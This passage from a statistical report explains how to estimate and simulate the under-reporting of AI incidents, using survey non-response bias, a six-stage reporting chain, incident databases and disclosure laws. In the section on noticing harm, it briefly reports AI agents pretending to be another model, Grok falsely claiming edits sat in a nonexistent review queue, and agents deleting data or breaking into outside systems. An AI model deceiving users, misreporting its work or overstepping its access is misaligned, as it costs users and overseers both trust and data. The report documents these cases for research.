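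Unmeasured poor health of this strength cannot explain the whole Swiss gap. People who died were about a third less likely to be in the Swiss sample than people who survived, whereas in the invented example and in Health 2000 they were only about 7% less likely to take part. Two features of the Swiss data probably account for much of the rest. The questionnaire went only to private households, but the registers also included nursing home residents. The sample also had few deaths soon after the survey date, with 4.8% of the year's deaths in January, compared with 9.3% in the population. Moser and colleagues suspect delays in updating the registers, and could not tell whether the office had counted people who died before answering as non-responders or excluded them. The difference between the weighting methods also shrank with longer follow-up. Some of the apparent effect of health on participation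 may therefore come from how the office drew up and processed the sample.

### When the worst-off are missing altogether

Poor health usually makes people less likely to take part, but some surveys may miss the sickest people entirely. Gustavson, Røysamb and Borren (2019), in *Preventing bias from selective non-response in population-based survey studies*, compared the two situations. They drew 500 samples of 1,000 people from each of several simulated populations. Two risk factors raised each person's health-problem score by 0.20 and 0.30 per unit, and the survey recorded the score in four categories. The tenth of people with the worst health were under-represented in some scenarios and completely absent in others. They also varied the response rate and how strongly non-response depended on the risk factors and on health.

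The table gives the average estimate of the weaker effect, whose true value is 0.20, from an analysis of participants only.

| Non-response depends on | Worst-off tenth under-represented, 70% respond | Worst-off tenth under-represented, 50% respond | Worst-off tenth absent, 70% respond | Worst-off tenth absent, 50% respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors and health, both weakly | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
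| Health only, strongly | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Risk factors only, strongly | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Risk factors and health, both strongly | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

When the worst-off tenth was missing, every estimate was 10% to 40% too low. People with more of the risk factor are more likely to be among the worst-off, so removing that group weakens the measured link between the risk factor and the outcome. The response rate made little difference except in the bottom row. Estimates were usually more accurate from a survey with a 50% response rate that included some very ill people than from one with a 70% response rate that included none.

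Gustavson and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus on recruiting at least some very ill people, even if this lowers the response rate. Their results support this where non-response depends only weakly on the risk factors, on health or on both. They support it much less in the bottom row, where the bias is worst, because including the very ill there moved the estimate only from 0.14 to 0.15, or from 0.12 to 0.13. In that row, fewer than four in five of the 95% intervals contained the true value of 0.20, whether or not the very ill took part. The advice also concerns estimates of associations. If the worst-off tenth are under-represented, the estimated share of people in very bad health will be too low even when the estimated effect of the risk factor is correct.

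Severity can also bias the odds ratio when a study records the outcome only as yes or no, even if smoking has no direct effect on participation. Suppose 60% of mild cases and 20% of severe cases take part, whether or not they smoke. If half of smokers' cases are severe but only a quarter of non-smokers' cases are, participation averages 40% among smokers' cases and 50% among non-smokers' cases. With equal participation among non-cases, the odds ratio is multiplied by 0.8, so 1.65 becomes 1.32. An AI incident database that records only whether harm occurred would have the same problem if journalists chose their stories by how bad the harm was.

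The resulting bias may be small in practice. Cornish, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 10,000 people for each scenario, modelled on a study of smoking in pregnancy and depression in the children at 18. When the chance of having depression data depended only on the severity of symptoms, the bias was generally small unless that dependence was strong. When severity affected participation differently in the children of smokers and non-smokers, the bias in the log odds ratio was larger, at 7% with a fifth of the outcomes missing and 34% with four fifths missing.

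### Uneven participation among people without the disease

Non-participation among healthy people alone can also bias an estimate. In a case-control study, researchers recruit people who have a disease and a comparison group of *controls* who don't, then compare how common a risk factor is in each. Aigner, Grittner and Becher (2018), in *Bias due to differential participation in case-control studies*, examined the bias that arises when controls' willingness to take part depends on a trait such as education. In their worked example, 20% of controls with less education respond and 80% of the others do. If people with less education also smoke more, smokers will be underrepresented among the controls who respond, and the study will estimate an odds ratio of 2.70 for smoking when the true value is 2.25.

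Aigner and colleagues simulated a population of three million, half of whom had the trait. The risk factor was present in 40% of people with the trait and 20% of those without it. They removed some of the controls according to the trait, drew 1,000 cases and 2,000 controls, and repeated this 1,000 times at overall response rates of 75%, 50% and 25%. They ran one version in which the trait had no effect of its own on the disease and another in which it roughly doubled the risk.

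The formula gives the size of the errors. If all cases take part, the factor for the trait reduces to $r(0,0)/r(0,1)$, the ratio of response rates among controls. The table shows the result for the simulated population, where response rates differ by 20 percentage points between controls without the trait and controls with it.

| Overall response among controls | Response without and with the trait | Overestimate for a risk factor linked to the trait | Overestimate for the trait itself |
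|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85% and 65% | 7% | 31% |
| 50% | 60% and 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 25% | 35% and 15% | 22% | 133% |

Aigner and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulated estimates. They counted an error as substantial when it exceeded 10%. For the linked risk factor, the error stayed below 10% if the gap in response rates was small and overall response was high. For the trait itself, the error exceeded 10% in most settings with unequal response. The overall response rate matters because they held the gap fixed in percentage points, and a 20-point gap is a much larger ratio when response is low (35% to 15%) than when it is high (85% to 65%).

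Adding education to the regression removes the error in the estimate for smoking, because the regression then compares people with the same level of education, who are equally likely to respond whether or not they smoke. It does not correct the estimate for education, which also requires knowing how common each level of education is in the population.

### Low participation by itself

Many epidemiologists hold that a low response rate alone is no reason to distrust an association. Schieve, Harris and colleagues (2018) agree, and in *Assessment of demographic and perinatal predictors of non-response* they tested this view on a study of autism in the US state of Georgia. Only 118 of the 422 invited families with a child likely to have autism completed the study, as did 159 of the 2,599 invited from the general population. Some families had moved away or did not qualify, and the researchers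 never reached many others. Birth certificates were available for everyone invited, so Schieve and colleagues could calculate the same odds ratios for all the invited families and for those who completed the study.

Several associations with autism changed little, even though only 6% of the comparison families remained. After adjustment for other traits, the odds ratio for premature birth was 1.9 among everyone invited and 1.8 among those who finished. Two others weakened. Before adjustment, children of mothers over 35 had 1.7 times the odds of autism in the invited group, but 1.2 times among those who finished. For mothers with more than 12 years of education, the odds ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.0, which means no association remained.

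This happened because education was more strongly associated with participation in the comparison group than among the autism families. According to the published percentages, about 35% of the more educated mothers and 22% of the less educated mothers in the autism families completed the study. In the comparison group, the figures were about 10% and 4%. The more educated mothers were therefore 1.6 times as likely to participate in the autism families and 2.6 times as likely in the comparison group. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives a factor of 0.61, which is enough to turn 1.7 into 1.0.

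The unchanged odds ratios are weaker evidence than they may seem. With 118 cases and 159 controls, the 95% interval for premature birth ran from 0.8 to 3.9, so a moderate bias could easily have gone unnoticed. Chung and Lin studied a larger group, 15,247 adults in a Taiwanese health survey, 88% of whom agreed to let researchers link their answers to insurance records. Among all participants, smokers had 0.69 times the odds of having had a proctoscopy, an examination of the lower bowel, in the past year. Among those who agreed to the linkage, the odds ratio was 0.76. Excluding the other 12% changed the odds ratio by about a tenth and did not change the conclusion that smokers have fewer examinations.

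Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue in *Collider scope* that selection can substantially distort associations, not just estimates of how common something is, contrary to a common assumption. Participation is a *collider* when two variables both influence it, and looking only at participants can then create a link between variables that are unrelated in the population. For example, if smoking had no effect on strokes, the formula shows that the participation rates that turned 1.65 into 0.99 would give an odds ratio of 0.6, and smoking would seem to protect people from strokes.

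Both positions are consistent with the formula. They differ over how often the outcome and the risk factor jointly affect participation in a way that can't be separated into an effect of each. There is some reason to expect a modest effect in a health survey that invites people years before they fall ill, because the outcome can be linked to participation only through its earlier causes. The person deciding whether to report an AI incident usually knows both the product and the harm, and may consider them together. For example, a company might disclose minor faults in all its products but not a serious one in its best-selling product.

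## Estimating the chance that an AI incident is reported

Without a list of all AI incidents, an analyst cannot calculate the probability that an incident is reported and has to estimate it. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass to appear in a public database. Separate estimates for each stage are easier to defend and improve than a single guess, such as 2%, because the analyst can use evidence that bears on only one stage. They also let the analyst account for severity, which can raise the probability at one stage and lower it at another.

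### Six stages

The values in this table are invented, to show how the calculation works.

| Stage | What has to happen | Chance | Left from 1,000 incidents | Likely effect of greater severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | 0.5 | 500 | Raises it if the harm is sudden |
| Attribution | Someone recognises AI's part in it | 0.6 | 300 | Usually raises it |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 0.7 | 210 | Raises it outside companies, may lower it inside |
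| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 0.3 | 63 | Raises it for the press, may lower it for companies |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 0.4 | 25 | Raises it |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 0.8 | 20 | Raises it |

The reporting probability is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2%. At that rate, 100 recorded incidents would correspond to about 5,000 that occurred.

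Each value is conditional on passing the earlier stages. If $S_1$ to $S_6$ stand for passing each stage, then

$$p = P(S_1)\times P(S_2\mid S_1)\times\cdots\times P(S_6\mid S_1,\dots,S_5).$$

The 0.3 for disclosure therefore applies to the 210 incidents in 1,000 that someone has noticed, linked to AI and recorded. If a survey found that 5% of all AI incidents reach a journalist or regulator, entering 0.05 at the disclosure stage would count the earlier losses twice. The right value would be 0.05/0.21, or about 0.24.

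Small errors at each stage compound. Lowering all six values by 0.1 gives a reporting probability of 0.5%, and raising them all by 0.1 gives 6%. The same 100 recorded incidents could therefore represent between about 1,650 and 20,000 actual incidents. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the likely range is closer to 1% to 3%. A simulation should therefore draw the six values separately in each run, unless there is reason to think they are all too high or all too low.

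No single estimate of the reporting probability will suit every kind of harm. Mengesha and colleagues expect a database to record a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates, but probably not a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes. Their figures for chatbots and self-harm imply a probability far below 2%. They found six individual cases in AIID for 2025, or between one and two for every million harmful conversations they estimate took place. They note that such a conversation is unlikely to enter a database unless physical harm follows.

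### Noticing the harm and linking it to AI

Some failures stay hidden until the AI system admits to them. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected screenshots and chat transcripts that users had posted on X. In one case, an AI agent pretended to be a different model for seven hours before confessing. In another, the chatbot Grok told a user for months that suggested edits were waiting in a review queue that didn't exist. Grok admitted this only when challenged, so a user who never asked would have had nothing to report.

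Sudden harm is easier to notice. One coding tool deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs. But with the credit-scoring model, each applicant sees only one refusal, so the total harm can be large while the chance of detection stays small. A simulation of this stage should make the chance of detection depend on how badly and how suddenly each person is harmed, not on the total harm across everyone affected.

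Linking a harm to AI can take much longer than noticing it. In October 2024 a student stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zürich. The indictment later revealed that he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack, and in September 2026 the case was among the newest entries on the front page of the AI Incident Database. A lesser crime might never have been investigated thoroughly enough to uncover the use of ChatGPT. The stages came in a different order here, because the crime was recorded long before anyone publicly linked it to AI. The calculation still works as long as each probability is conditional on the stages that came before it.

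Even a serious investigation may leave the cause of an incident unclear. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about causes and severity is unavoidable. The problem is worse when an analyst wants to count a specific kind of failure. Shaffer Shane and colleagues were looking for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers did not intend. Their most harmful cases, including deleted databases and a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud service, were hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes, even though the harm was obvious.

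### What companies record and disclose

The company that builds or runs an AI system is often best placed to explain its failures. McGregor (2026), who founded AIID, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that legal liability discourages companies from writing those explanations down. Someone who sues for damages must show that harm occurred. A company's own account of the harm and its cause would be useful evidence, and that person's lawyers may be able to get it through discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit obtains documents from the other. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other lawsuits waiting on the result.

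According to McGregor, many companies collect user complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws, but don't call them incidents or harms. He advises companies to gather incident information internally and have their lawyers turn it into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase their liability. That might make products safer, but it would add little to the public record.

If McGregor is right, companies have the most reason to keep quiet about the gravest incidents, since the potential damages are largest. But he argues from incentives and eight years of experience, not from a count of incidents that companies left unrecorded. Lawsuits also create public records. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, counted 173 lawsuits over generative or other advanced AI filed from 2023 to 2025. Fear of liability probably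 matters most when only the company knows what happened, but even then it doesn't always prevent disclosure. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their own agents had broken into outside systems.

The two measurements of how often companies acknowledge incidents are both low. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared incidents from three public databases with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Of the 1,901 incidents with filings from before and after the event, the company itself reported only 33, or 1.7%.

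The other measurement comes from AIID, whose editors have tagged official responses to incidents since 2023. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 163 reports with this tag. Only five were official statements in which a developer or user of the system acknowledged the incident on its own initiative. Most of the rest were replies to journalists or regulators, or reactions from victims and lawmakers.

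Neither figure can be used as the value for disclosure in the chain, because every incident in both studies was already public. The value needed is the share of incidents known only to the company that the company then discloses, and nobody can calculate that from a database of public incidents. Once an incident is public, a company may see no point in reporting it, or may speak more freely because there is no secret left to keep. SEC filings are also meant to inform investors, and at a very large company a single incident may be too small to matter to them even if it badly hurt someone.

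The filings are more useful for showing how disclosure varies with the type of harm. Allmendinger and colleagues also checked whether a company's filings warned of the general type of risk involved, before or after the incident. The filings did so for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Although these warnings are not incident reports, the gap fits the view that companies disclose what could cost them money. Giving both kinds of harm the same disclosure value would be a mistake.

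### What users post

Users don't face the same liability, and their posts contain many incidents that the databases lack. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 3.4 million posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026 that mentioned AI and a problem and included an image or a link to a chat. A language model discarded all but 183,420, and a stronger model scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. After removing duplicates and experiments, the researchers had 698 incidents that scored 5 or more, in which an AI system appeared to act against someone's intentions, conceal something or both.

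AIID had captured only a small fraction of these. The researchers attribute the gap to the databases' reliance on news, which tends to favour novel, emotional or deadly events over technical ones. Part of the gap may instead arise at the scope stage, because most of the incidents were fairly minor (516 of the 698 scored exactly 5) and an editor might not count a coding agent that ignored an instruction as harm or near harm. The distinction matters in a simulation because more contributors would improve capture but would not change which incidents qualify for the database.

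Posts on X also leave out some incidents. Professional developers may have to keep their work confidential, and less technical users may not realise that anything odd has happened. X attracts an unusually large share of technology workers, so posts there probably over-represent coding agents compared with, say, AI in schools or hospitals.

Some posts may also describe events that never happened, since a screenshot is easy to fake and an ordinary error can look like deception. The six-stage chain covers only real incidents that are missing from the data, so a simulation of user reports also needs a rate of false reports. Without one, every post would count as genuine and the simulation would overestimate the harm.

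### How the two databases are filled

AIID and AIM both rely mainly on news, but they collect it in very different ways. The table compares them as of mid-2026, and its last two rows cover Mengesha and colleagues' search for chatbot self-harm cases in 2025.

| | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| How entries arrive | People submit articles and other documents, which editors review | Language models sort groups of news articles automatically |
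| Incidents | 1,460 | 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards |
| Entries matching the self-harm question | 12 | 77 |
| Individual cases among them | 6 | 3 |

AIM is about six times the size of AIID but held fewer individual cases on this question. The searches differed because Mengesha and colleagues limited the AIM search to US incidents and certain kinds of AI system. In both databases, though, the number of entries was still a poor guide to the number of cases.

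AIM is likely to contain duplicates because it processes news in a rolling four-day window. Articles about the same event that appear more than four days apart may become separate incidents, so a death, the lawsuit that follows and the settlement could produce three entries. Like AIM, AIID contains entries that aren't about one specific incident. Its twelve matches included three reports of safety tests and three broader stories, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

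An analyst who simulates AIM therefore has to add entries as well as remove incidents. If $N$ incidents happen and each has a probability $p$ of being captured, the expected number of entries is

$$N\,p\,m + c,$$

where $m$ is the average number of entries per captured incident and $c$ is the number of entries that describe no single incident. A rise in any of these four quantities would increase the count.

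AIID depends on the habits of a few people. By mid-2026, 123 named contributors had sent 84% of its 5,866 submissions, an average of about 40 each. In data from March 2025, Richards and colleagues found that most submitters had sent only one report, while a handful had sent hundreds, and that the most active were current or former AIID editors. Seven incidents involved police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and the researchers suspect that this reflects the interests of a small team of editors. The chance that AIID captures an incident could change noticeably if one very active contributor took up a new subject or stopped contributing.

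Most contributors submit stories they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search in other languages. The Zürich entry cites a German-language news site, but Richards and colleagues describe the reports as almost exclusively in English, so language should affect the capture value.

Entries can also be added years late. In September 2026, AIID's front page showed, among its newest entries, the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate readers to monitor his wife, which local television had reported in October 2022. Counts for recent years will therefore keep growing. Allmendinger and colleagues also didn't know when the harm began for 865 of their 1,901 incidents and had to use the date in the database.

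More recent totals measure different things. AIID's newest incident in September 2026 was numbered 1,697, but that is an identifier, not a count. In the same month, Allmendinger and colleagues combined AIID, AIM and a third collection called AIAAIC, and counted 9,001 separate incidents since 2016. Of these, 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC. The other 6,129 came from AIM, after the researchers dropped stories without actual harm, merged duplicates and removed incidents already in the other two collections.

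### The same severity, but different witnesses

Severity can have a large effect on the reporting probability or almost none, depending on who sees the incident. The invented values below compare public harm, such as a robot injuring a pedestrian, with harm that only the company knows about, such as an agent corrupting the company's records.

| Stage | Minor, in public | Grave, in public | Minor, inside a company | Grave, inside a company |
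|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Attribution | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Recording | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Disclosure | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Capture | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Scope | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| **Reporting probability** | **0.2%** | **43%** | **0.3%** | **0.6%** |

A grave incident is almost 200 times as likely to be recorded as a minor one if it happens in public, but only twice as likely if it happens inside the company, where fear of liability offsets most of the increase in likelihood at the other stages. If a street robot and an office agent each caused 100 grave incidents, the database would probably contain 43 of the robot's and at most one of the agent's. With equal exposure, the robot would seem about 70 times as dangerous.

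The simulation needs to account for who can witness each incident as well as how severe it is. Who can witness an incident often depends on the product, and the analyst can usually judge this from how people use the product, without knowing how many incidents happened.

### Does attention raise reporting, or does routine lower it?

Researchers disagree about how the reporting probability changes over time. Mengesha and colleagues warn that rising media attention can be mistaken for rising harm. Trout and colleagues accept that attention brings in more reports, but they also expect individual incidents to get less coverage as AI becomes routine, and they suspect that this second effect "heavily dominates". Richards and colleagues give some reason to agree, since the press tends to pick surprising or controversial events and is therefore less likely to cover familiar failures.

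A change in the chance that an incident is reported could reverse a conclusion about risk. Trout and colleagues built an index of incidents from AIID entries, lawsuits and company reports on moderation and account bans, and another index of AI use. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew almost fourfold and the use index about nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by 80%. They consider this consistent with AI becoming more reliable, but warn that the incident index is noisy and that three yearly figures cannot establish a trend. The risk would not have changed if the chance that an incident entered the index had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, and would have fallen by 87% if that chance had risen by half.

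Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in posts on X in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only by a factor of 1.7, and complaints about AI in general by a factor of 1.3. Growing interest in the subject is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. But AI systems did not necessarily misbehave more often per use. Several new agent products came out during those months, so exposure probably rose, and users may also have become better at posting convincing evidence.

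The chance that an AI incident is reported may be rising for new kinds of failure, which attract attention, and falling for old ones, which have become routine. A single trend for all AI incidents would then overstate reporting for some and understate it for others. For vehicles, compulsory crash reports could help show whether reporting is rising or falling, because they provide a separate count to compare with the news. For most other AI systems, an analyst has to run the simulation once with reporting rising and once with it falling, and check whether the conclusion holds in both cases.

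### What the law requires

Compulsory reporting should raise the probability that an incident is disclosed, but the three main AI laws cover few incidents and make little information public. In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other AI-specific reporting duties except sector rules, such as those for crashes and medical devices.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
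|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Every developer of a frontier model | A handful of frontier developers |
| What they must report | Serious incidents | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| What the public sees | No publication required | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | No publication required |

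Under the EU law, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that no one is responsible for combining them, and that the definition of "serious incident" leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until those duties apply, a lack of official reports on these systems is not evidence that no incidents have occurred.

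Summaries of the Californian law differ on whom it covers. CalMatters (2025) described it as applying only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and MultiState (2025) linked incident reporting to the same threshold. The text of the law, which the legal website Counsel Stack reproduces, places the reporting duty on any "frontier developer". An analysis by the California State Assembly gives the same interpretation. Only "large" frontier developers must also provide the state with summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

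A developer in California must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to MultiState, the law defines a catastrophe as injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, although some security breaches and losses of control also qualify as critical safety incidents. The law would not normally cover a chatbot that contributed to one person's suicide. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also accepts them from the public, and they are exempt from public records requests.

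New York's law takes effect in January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the Californian law into practice, says that Illinois has since adopted a similar framework. On 18 November 2026, California published recommendations that include wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations have not changed the reporting duty. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would create a path to federal incident reporting. McGregor, who wrote just after the bill was introduced, expected a difficult political fight over its definitions and thresholds.

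Of the stages in the chain, these laws mainly affect disclosure, and only to a government office. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never investigates may have nothing to report. If every developer complied, the official file would contain every known incident above the threshold but perhaps none below it. AIID would gain little, because its contributors cannot see the reports.

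The first public figures from California should come in the yearly summary, due on 1 January 2027 according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will cover only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, and the law requires the office to combine them and remove identifying details. Outsiders will therefore be unable to match those incidents to entries in AIID or AIM and use the overlap to estimate how many incidents all the records missed.

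## Running the simulation for AI incidents

Two examples show how to simulate AI incident reports and how wrong the resulting estimates can be. In the first, one system has twice as many incidents as another but slightly fewer records. In the second, the risk falls by 20% but appears to rise by 33%. All the inputs are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

### The algorithm

1. Choose the exposure $E$ and the risk $r$ for each system or year, and decide which true figure the estimate should match, such as the ratio of two risks.
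2. Draw the number of incidents from a Poisson distribution with mean $Er$.
3. Make each incident severe with probability $q$, and minor otherwise.
4. Let each severe incident enter the record with probability $p_s$ and each minor one with probability $p_m$. The analyst can build these values from the six reporting stages.
5. Estimate the risk, or the ratio of two risks, from the recorded incidents and the exposure alone, and calculate a 95% interval.
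6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with the same inputs, for example 10,000 times.
7. Report the bias, the coverage and the simulation error of each.

With $K_1$ and $K_2$ recorded incidents, the usual estimate and 95% interval for the ratio of two risks are

$$\frac{K_2/E_2}{K_1/E_1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{K_2/E_2}{K_1/E_1}\times\exp\left(\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{K_1}+\frac{1}{K_2}}\right).$$

Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, advise planning a simulation study by writing down its aims, how it generates data, the true quantity of interest, the methods under test and the measures of performance. A more recent guide, *Tidy simulation* (2025), uses the same checklist. Morris and colleagues also warn against confusing what the person running the simulation knows with what the analyst could know. This would happen here if step 5 used the true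 number of incidents, or the severity of incidents that never entered the record.

Simulation error arises because the number of runs is finite. For bias, it is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by the square root of the number of runs $n$. For coverage $c$, it is $\sqrt{c(1-c)/n}$. Reducing this error to half a percentage point takes 1,900 runs if coverage is near 95% and 10,000 if it is near 50%. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 medical statistics papers with simulations and found that 93 didn't mention simulation error.

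The program should set the seed of its random-number generator once, at the start. Resetting it in every run can make supposedly separate runs share random numbers. The program should also log failed runs. If a system has only three expected records, about 5% of runs will have none, and a ratio with that system in the denominator will be undefined. Dropping those runs without comment would bias the results, because they fail when the system has too few records.

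The average number of records needs no simulation. It equals

$$E\,r\,\big[q\,p_s+(1-q)\,p_m\big],$$

so an analyst can use it to check the code before adding anything complicated. The results for the two examples come from direct calculations of this kind, and a program that follows the seven steps should reproduce them to within its simulation error. Simulation becomes necessary when incidents affect one another's chances of entering the record, or when the counts are too small for the usual approximations.

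An analyst should also label where each input comes from. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) simulates crime in Bolivia and separates figures based on national surveys from outside evidence and from assumptions about how crime works. The simulation counts crimes and formal reports separately, and the chance of a report depends partly on trust in institutions. In a 2025 survey, 13.7% of people had been victims of crime within a year, and 16.9% of those victims had made a formal report.

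Bolivia's survey measured reporting by asking victims directly. Simulations of AI incidents usually have no such survey to draw on, so their reporting probabilities belong under "assumption" even when their exposure figures come from good data.

### Two systems with almost the same record

Suppose systems A and B each have a million uses in a year. A has fewer incidents but more severe ones.

| | System A | System B |
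|---|---|---|
| Minor incidents (assumed) | 900 | 1,950 |
| Severe incidents (assumed) | 100 | 50 |
| All incidents | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Minor incidents recorded, at 2% (assumed) | 18 | 39 |
| Severe incidents recorded, at 50% (assumed) | 50 | 25 |
| Expected records | 68 | 64 |

B has twice as many incidents per use as A but 6% fewer expected records. The number of records varies by chance, so A has more records than B in about 62% of runs and fewer in about 35%, with ties in the rest. A typical 95% interval for B's risk relative to A's runs from 0.67 to 1.32, and only about 1% of the intervals contain the true ratio of 2. Most analysts would report no clear difference between the systems from such data.

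The comparison is correct if the analyst splits the record by severity. B has half as many recorded severe incidents as A (25 and 50) and about 2.2 times as many minor ones (39 and 18). Both ratios are correct because the same reporting probabilities (2% and 50%) apply to both systems, so they cancel within each level of severity.

Even when the true totals are known, which system is more dangerous depends on how much worse a severe incident is than a minor one. If it is 21 times as bad, A and B do equal harm. An analyst who simply adds up the recorded incidents is in effect making this judgement without noticing. A severe incident is 25 times as likely as a minor one to be recorded, so it counts 25 times as much in the total.

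### A falling risk that appears to rise

The second example follows one system for two years. Its use doubles, it becomes safer, and incidents become more likely to enter the record.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses (assumed) | 10 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per 100,000 uses (assumed) | 10 | 8 |
| Minor incidents, 95% of the total (assumed) | 950 | 1,520 |
| Severe incidents, 5% of the total (assumed) | 50 | 80 |
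| Chance that a minor incident enters the record (assumed) | 1% | 2% |
| Chance that a severe incident enters the record (assumed) | 40% | 60% |
| Expected records | 29.5 | 78.4 |
| Records per million uses | 2.95 | 3.92 |

The number of records grows by a factor of 2.7. An analyst who knows that use has doubled will divide by two and conclude that the risk rose by 33%, although it fell by 20%. Dividing by two corrects for exposure but not for the rise in the average reporting probability from 2.95% to 4.9%.

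Smaller changes in reporting would also have hidden the improvement. The apparent risk would have risen by 6% if only minor incidents had become more likely to be reported, and by 7% if only severe incidents had. A 20% fall in risk looks like a rise whenever the average reporting probability grows by more than a quarter.

Splitting by severity helps less here than it did with A and B. Recorded severe incidents appear to rise by 20%, from 2 to 2.4 per million uses, because severe incidents became more likely to be reported. The error is smaller than for minor incidents, which appear to rise by 60%, but the direction is still wrong.

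A different history would produce the same totals. Suppose the reporting probabilities stay at 1% and 40%, and the share of incidents that are severe doubles from 5% to 10%. The second year then has 1,440 minor and 160 severe incidents, which lead to 14.4 and 64 records, again 78.4 in total. The overall risk still falls by 20%, but the risk of a severe incident rises by 60%, which might well call for action. An analyst with only the yearly totals could not tell the two histories apart, but the severity of the recorded incidents would help, since 64 of the 78.4 are severe in this version and only 48 in the original.

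### Why more data does not help

The table shows whether a larger record brings the estimate closer to the truth. It repeats the second example with a tenth of the system's use and with ten times as much, keeping everything else the same. The true ratio of the two risks is 0.8 throughout.

| Expected records | Typical estimate | Typical 95% interval | Intervals that contain 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
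| 3 and 8 | 1.33 | 0.35 to 5.07 | 98% |
| 29.5 and 78.4 | 1.33 | 0.87 to 2.03 | About a third |
| 295 and 784 | 1.33 | 1.16 to 1.52 | Almost none |

The smallest record has the best coverage, but only because its interval is too wide to be of much use. (The 98% excludes runs with no records in the first year.) An analyst with the middle-sized record would rightly say that the risk might have gone up or down, but with the largest record would report a statistically significant increase. Morris and colleagues write that intervals around a biased estimate "zero-in on the wrong value" as the data grow, so they advise testing several sample sizes whenever an estimate may be biased.

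The interval is too narrow because it accounts for chance but assumes that reporting stayed the same. An analyst could express uncertainty about reporting with a simple method that Mengesha and colleagues use for their estimates of harm and exposure. The analyst gives a best guess and a factor $u$, and the program draws values from a log-normal distribution, 95% of which lie between the guess divided by $u$ and the guess multiplied by $u$.

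Suppose the analyst's best guess is that reporting didn't change, but it could plausibly have halved or doubled, so that $u$ is 2. The interval for the ratio of risks widens from 0.87–2.03 to 0.59–2.99, which includes the true ratio of 0.8. Ten times as much data would narrow it only to 0.66–2.69. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about reporting, and more incident records of the same kind don't reduce that uncertainty.

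### Changing the reporting rule

So far, reporting has depended on severity. The next table applies other reporting rules to the same two examples. It gives the ratio an analyst would find on average in a large record, with the true value in the heading.

| Reporting rule (assumed) | B compared with A, all incidents (2.0) | B compared with A, severe only (0.5) | Year 2 compared with year 1, all incidents (0.8) | Year 2 compared with year 1, severe only (0.8) |
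|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all incidents | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| More for severe incidents, stable over time | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| More for severe incidents, rising over time | 0.94 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
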